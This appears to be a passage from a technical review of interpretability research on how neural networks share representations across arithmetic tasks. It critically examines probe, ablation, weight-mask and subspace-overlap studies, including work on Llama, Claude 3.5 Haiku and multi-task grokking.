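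Yudin also trained separate probes at each layer from 15 to 22 and deleted the probes' directions one layer at a time. Deleting them at layer 18, 19 or 20 alone cut weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25% but did not affect accuracy on questions about capital cities. Yudin describes these layers as holding independent copies, but the drops fit better with a single sum that travels through the residual stream from layer to layer, so that deleting it at any point removes it for all later layers. If the copies were independent, deleting one should do little harm, because the others would remain.

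The two experiments also gave different results at layer 18. Deleting twelve directions there lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points in one and by more than 40 in the other, and Yudin does not explain why. Deleting the directions at all eight layers at once left weekday accuracy at 29%, slightly higher than after some of the single-layer deletions. Since chance is 14%, the model must have some information about the answer that the probes miss, as the tests with the 28 neurons also suggest. It is unclear how much of that information consists of spare copies.

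Steering several layers at once may have failed because the push was too large. When Yudin applied the published strength at all layers from 18 to 22, the success rate fell from 44% to 6% for weekdays and from 60% to 0% for months. Yudin got better results with a gentler method, which computed the average activation for each weekday and moved along a curve through these averages from Monday to Friday. The model's answer passed through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On a straight line between the same two end points, the answer halfway was Sunday.

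### Reuse in other models

Feucht and colleagues warn that the mechanism they found in Llama 3.1 8B may not exist in other models. Yudin found strong probes in Qwen-2.5-7B only for periods 2 and 100, and calls this evidence preliminary.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, gives independent evidence of reuse from a different model and method. Anthropic studied its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by splitting the activations into features, learned components that each respond to a recognisable pattern. For 36 + 59, the model estimates the sum along one path and computes its last digit along another. A feature on the second path responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

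The same feature was active in texts that contain no visible sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval began at minute 6 and intervals in earlier rows had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

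This intervention changes the answer predictably, which is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the feature outside explicit arithmetic. But the evidence covers only one feature and one detailed example, and the feature looks more like an entry in an addition table than a position on a circle. The two descriptions may still overlap, because a feature that depends only on the last digits repeats with period 10, as some of Llama's neurons do.

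The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. When the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate other features that use the 9 to reach 27. Llama similarly computes 14 for "six months after August" and converts it before answering.

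## What does sharing imply about how a multi-task network is organised?

Two tasks that share a direction may still be separate in other ways. A network is modular if different parts do different jobs, but "part" can mean a set of weights, a subspace of the residual stream, or a component whose output several tasks use, and each meaning needs its own test.

| Organisation | Test |
|---|---|
| Tasks use different weights | Delete the weights one task needs and check the other task |
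| Tasks use different subspaces | Delete the directions one task needs and check the other task |
| Tasks use a common component but treat its output differently | Copy the output from one task into the other and check whether the answer changes as predicted |

A network can be modular in the directions it uses for each task without being modular in its weights. For example, the circles for addition and multiplication can lie in perpendicular planes even if both use every coordinate of the embedding, so that the tasks share weights. Conversely, two separate groups of neurons can write to the same direction.

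*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that recurrent networks that learned 11 cognitive tasks can use the same units for different tasks but keep the tasks in separate subspaces. In networks with one type of activation function, only 30% of units specialised in one of two tasks that had no computation in common. Most units contributed similarly to both, even though the two tasks occupied separate subspaces.

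Tasks that share parts of a network also don't necessarily share a method. In language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task. The 28 addition neurons in Llama are better evidence of a common component because researchers also moved the sum from one task to another.

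### Do networks reuse weights?

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this on addition and multiplication modulo 100. They trained one network on both operations and froze its weights. Then they gave each weight an on/off switch and trained the switches on addition alone, penalising each weight left on. The weights that stayed on formed a mask for addition. They repeated the procedure for multiplication and compared the two masks.

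The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which limits how much the masks can overlap. Even if multiplication reused all of addition's weights, the shared weights would make up only 26% of the weights in use.

In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to take four numbers and output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. The networks learned addition twice instead of learning it once and using it for both pairs. When the researchers deleted the weights needed for a + b, a recurrent network's accuracy fell to 2% on that sum and stayed at 100% on c + d. In a feedforward network, accuracy was 20% on a + b and 94% on c + d.

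To check that the method could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers received identical signals. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers. They concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. In Yudin's four-task network, all tasks use the same number tokens and the same unembedding, so some overlap would be unsurprising even between unrelated tasks.

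### An addition circuit that learns to subtract

Addition and subtraction of ordinary decimal numbers share parts of a network when they share inputs and outputs. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer to add multi-digit numbers. They copied its weights into the first two layers of a three-layer network and trained that network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the 14 networks built this way soon performed both operations accurately.

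In one example network, addition questions used 42 of the 48 inserted nodes, where a node is an attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position. Subtraction questions used 40 when the answer was positive and 29 when it was negative. At least 34 nodes must therefore have served both addition and positive-answer subtraction. Networks that learned both operations from scratch also reused nodes, so the insertion alone doesn't explain the sharing.

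The old circuit had to change, however. When Quirke and colleagues reset the inserted weights to their original values every 100 steps, the model was less accurate. When the weights were free to change, a node that had computed only the last digit of a sum typically learned to compute three results at once. For the digits 7 and 3, these are 7 + 3 = 0, 7 − 3 = 4 and 3 − 7 = 6, all modulo 10. The last layer then selects the result needed to answer the question.

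The operations shared nodes but kept some information in different directions. Both types of subtraction represented the borrow along nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9. The direction for addition's carry had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the borrow direction. These figures come from one network and one random seed. In this network, addition and subtraction shared weights but used largely separate subspaces.

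### Three operations in one trunk

Xu's two studies of addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97 examine weights more closely. The tasks share a trunk, meaning all the transformer layers, and only their output matrices are separate.

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu reports that multiplication generalises first, x² + y² second and addition last. This order held in all three runs with the strongest weight decay, but in only six of the 15 runs overall. At the weakest weight decay that produced generalisation, x² + y² came last in two runs and first in the third. Xu suggests that x² + y² follows multiplication because both have multiplicative structure. But a network can also compute x² + y² by relabelling each number as its square and adding angles, which makes the task closely related to addition.

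Xu saved the weights throughout training, treated each saved copy as a single vector, and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the weights changed. Xu then rebuilt the final network from its starting weights plus only the part of the total change that lay in the leading directions. Although the networks had more than 300,000 weights, between three and ten directions were enough for over 90% accuracy on every task.

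Other ways of simplifying or disturbing the change failed in a two-task network, where guessing gives about 1%:

| What Xu did to the change from start to finish | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kept the 64 strongest of 128 components in each matrix | 0.8–1.1% |
| Kept only the larger half of the individual changes | chance |
| Multiplied the whole change by 0.95 or 1.05 | 0.7–1.5% |

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) repeated the comparison with three tasks, three network sizes and five strengths of weight decay. (The paper cites work from February 2026, so the year on its first page is probably a typo.) Keeping 64 components per trunk matrix, with output matrices and embeddings left intact, gave 3–87% accuracy, usually lower with stronger weight decay. Five training directions gave 93–99%. Xu calls this pattern "holographic", meaning that the solution needs few directions in the space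 of all weights but nearly the full rank of each matrix.

The term "holographic" is a little misleading, because a fragment of a real hologram still shows the whole image, whereas these networks fail when they lose part of their weights. The term refers to two measurable results. A few training directions succeed where truncating the matrices fails, and removing any one of the three leading directions damages all three tasks.

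Xu's work uses "superposition" less consistently. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* uses it to describe several tasks whose weight changes fit into the same few training directions. It later says that the tasks rely on geometric separation "rather than superposition", because their output matrices are nearly perpendicular. The two statements are compatible if the first is about weights and the second is about what the output matrices read from the trunk.

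### How much of the pattern comes from the random start?

The low number of training directions is weaker evidence about the solution than it seems, because a single direction, the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, is always enough to rebuild a trained network exactly. Xu's count therefore depends on how the path between those weights bends during training. The directions also don't compress the network, as Xu suggests they do, because each is a list as long as the network's own list of weights, so five of them take up five times as much storage.

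Weight decay may also explain the high rank of the matrices. Networks start with random weights, and at Xu's learning rate and strongest weight decay, decay alone would shrink these to less than a thousandth of their initial values in 7,000 steps. The change from start to finish therefore includes the initial random weights with their signs reversed. This part of the change lies along one direction in the space of all weights, but has full rank in each matrix. A network that decayed without learning anything would show the same contrast.

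Xu's measurements fit this explanation. Capturing 90% of the squared size of a matrix's change took about half of its components, and capturing 99% took nearly 80%. For a large square matrix of random numbers, theory gives 51% and 77%. If a researcher keeps only 64 components, part of the random initial weights stays in the network as noise. Stronger weight decay would make this worse if it left smaller final weights, since the initial weights would then make up more of the change.

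This is an inference, and one could test it by truncating the final matrices instead of the changes. It also doesn't explain why a 5% change in scale was so harmful, because a change that small restores only a twentieth of the random start.

Xu also disturbed training by removing part of each gradient that lay outside the leading directions. In the two-task network, removing 1% delayed generalisation by 29%, and removing 7% tripled the time it took. At 10%, the network did not generalise within the 50,000 steps allowed. Xu interprets this as a sharp threshold, but addition had already needed 42,600 steps at 7%, so the network may simply have run out of time. Oddly, the network did generalise when 50% was removed, after about 37,000 steps. These results come from one random seed.

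### How much overlap arises by chance?

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. To judge whether tasks share a direction or are kept separate, we need to compare the overlap between their directions with the overlap expected between unrelated ones.

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in 384 dimensions add up to 1, so for a random direction each one averages 1/384. We can rotate the space so that any given plane lies along two of the coordinates, so on average 2/384, or 0.5%, of a random direction's squared length lies in that plane. In d dimensions, the probability that this share exceeds t is (1 − t)^((d − 2)/2).

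| Dimensions | Average share in one plane | Share that 5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 128 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 28% |

The last row applies if the activations vary in only 20 dimensions. The threshold also rises when a researcher searches for the best match. If they compare a parity direction with all 74 Fourier planes of a network with P = 149, the best share must exceed about 3.7% to be surprising. A share of 10% would be clear evidence of some overlap, but 90% of the parity direction would still lie outside that plane.

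Chance accounts for some of the separation that Xu reports. In the three-task networks, the cosines between the output matrices were between −0.01 and 0.008. Each matrix has 97 × 128 = 12,416 entries, and two random matrices of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.009. A cosine of zero also doesn't show that two matrices read different directions. If one matrix reads a wave of frequency 1 from a direction and the other reads a wave of frequency 2 from the same direction, their cosine is exactly zero.

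Xu also measured the overlap between the gradient subspaces of different tasks, which averaged 0.06 to 0.12. If each subspace has ten directions, as in Xu's removal test, random subspaces would overlap by 0.08 in 128 dimensions and by 0.04 in 256. The tasks' subspaces would then overlap about as much as random ones, or more.

The removal test is better evidence of separation. Xu deleted ten directions chosen from the gradients of the addition loss. Addition lost 10 to 35 percentage points of accuracy, while the other tasks lost less than one. Part of this selectivity could come from the output matrices, since the addition loss has no gradient in the matrix that multiplication uses. Inside the trunk, Xu's selectivity index was lower, at 0.65 to 0.88, meaning the average damage to the other tasks was 6% to 21% of the damage to the target task.

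Xu's test suggests that the weights contain directions that matter mostly to one task, even though no single matrix belongs to that task. As Xu describes it, the test deletes directions from the vector of all the network's weights. Xu, however, presents the result as separation in activations that is invisible in the weights.

### The same shape in different subspaces

A network can also arrange numbers in the same shape for different tasks without storing them in the same place. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examines how four language models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity and primality.

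When the points from one task were shifted, rotated and rescaled to fit those from another, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled, so the relative positions of the numbers were much the same across tasks. But in Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the main directions of one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The highest figures, 36% to 42%, were for "the number after" and "the number before".

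An overlap of 20% is low, but random subspaces with a few dozen dimensions in a space with thousands would overlap by only about 1%. The tasks therefore seem to share some directions but not others. Hu and colleagues suggest that separate subspaces prevent interference, but they did not test this with interventions.

For modular arithmetic, their result means that two similar circles are not evidence of a shared plane, because a network could hold one circle for addition and an identical copy for another task in a perpendicular plane.

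Hu and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction that separates odd from even numbers and the direction of increasing size. It was 88.8 degrees, which they take as a sign that the model encodes parity independently of size. However, their choice of numbers makes a right angle likely anyway, because the odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even numbers in that range both average 5. The primes in this range average 4.25 and the composite numbers 6.75, and the angle between the primality and size directions was further from a right angle, at 68.8 degrees.

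### A direction that one task needs and another can spare

Two tasks that use the same plane may not depend on it equally. The modulo-7 example illustrates this, though only as a prediction from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. Suppose a network adds with frequencies 1 and 3 at equal strength and reads parity only from the frequency-3 plane, and that one of the two planes is then removed wherever it occurs.

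| Plane removed | Margin of the right sum | Sums correct | Parity questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | all 49 | all 49 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.38 | all 49 | at best 25, by guessing "even" |
| Frequency 1 | 0.38 | all 49 | all 49 |
| Both | 0 | 7, by guessing | at best 25, by guessing "even" |

The network needs the plane of frequency 3 to compute parity, but it can still add correctly without that plane as long as frequency 1 remains. Addition does use the plane, however, since removing it reduces the margin between the correct sum and the alternatives. If the unembedding multiplies all scores by ten, the removal raises the probability assigned to wrong sums from about 0.00002% to 4.4%. A researcher who checked only whether the sums were correct would miss this effect, so ablation studies should report the loss or the logits as well as accuracy, for every task the network can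 perform.

Yudin's network would show the same asymmetry if parity depended on the plane of k = 74 and addition used several other frequencies. Removing that plane would then destroy parity but leave most sums correct, even if both tasks used it.

Removing one component at a time can also miss components that do the same job as others. Quirke and colleagues mapped a network that adds and subtracts six-digit numbers by ablating each node to see whether it mattered. When they kept only the nodes on this map, addition retained 89% of its accuracy, but subtraction retained only about 50% for positive answers and 37% for negative ones. The map had missed attention heads that deliver the borrow, because several did the same job and the network still worked without any one of them. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94%.

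Deleting the frequency-3 plane would remove parity from the modulo-7 network with little other visible damage, but a network with a spare parity signal at another frequency could keep the ability, or regain it with a little more training. Xu argues that holographic encoding makes abilities hard to remove by editing individual matrices. That may be true, but Xu's own removal test damaged one task and largely spared the others by deleting ten directions across all the matrices.

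An edit can leave a network more fragile without reducing its accuracy. After losing frequency 3, the modulo-7 network still gets every sum right, but it depends entirely on frequency 1. If a later edit removes frequency 1 to change another task, addition fails too, even though the original network could have lost frequency 1 without losing accuracy. Checking only accuracy after each edit would not reveal the problem until the second edit.
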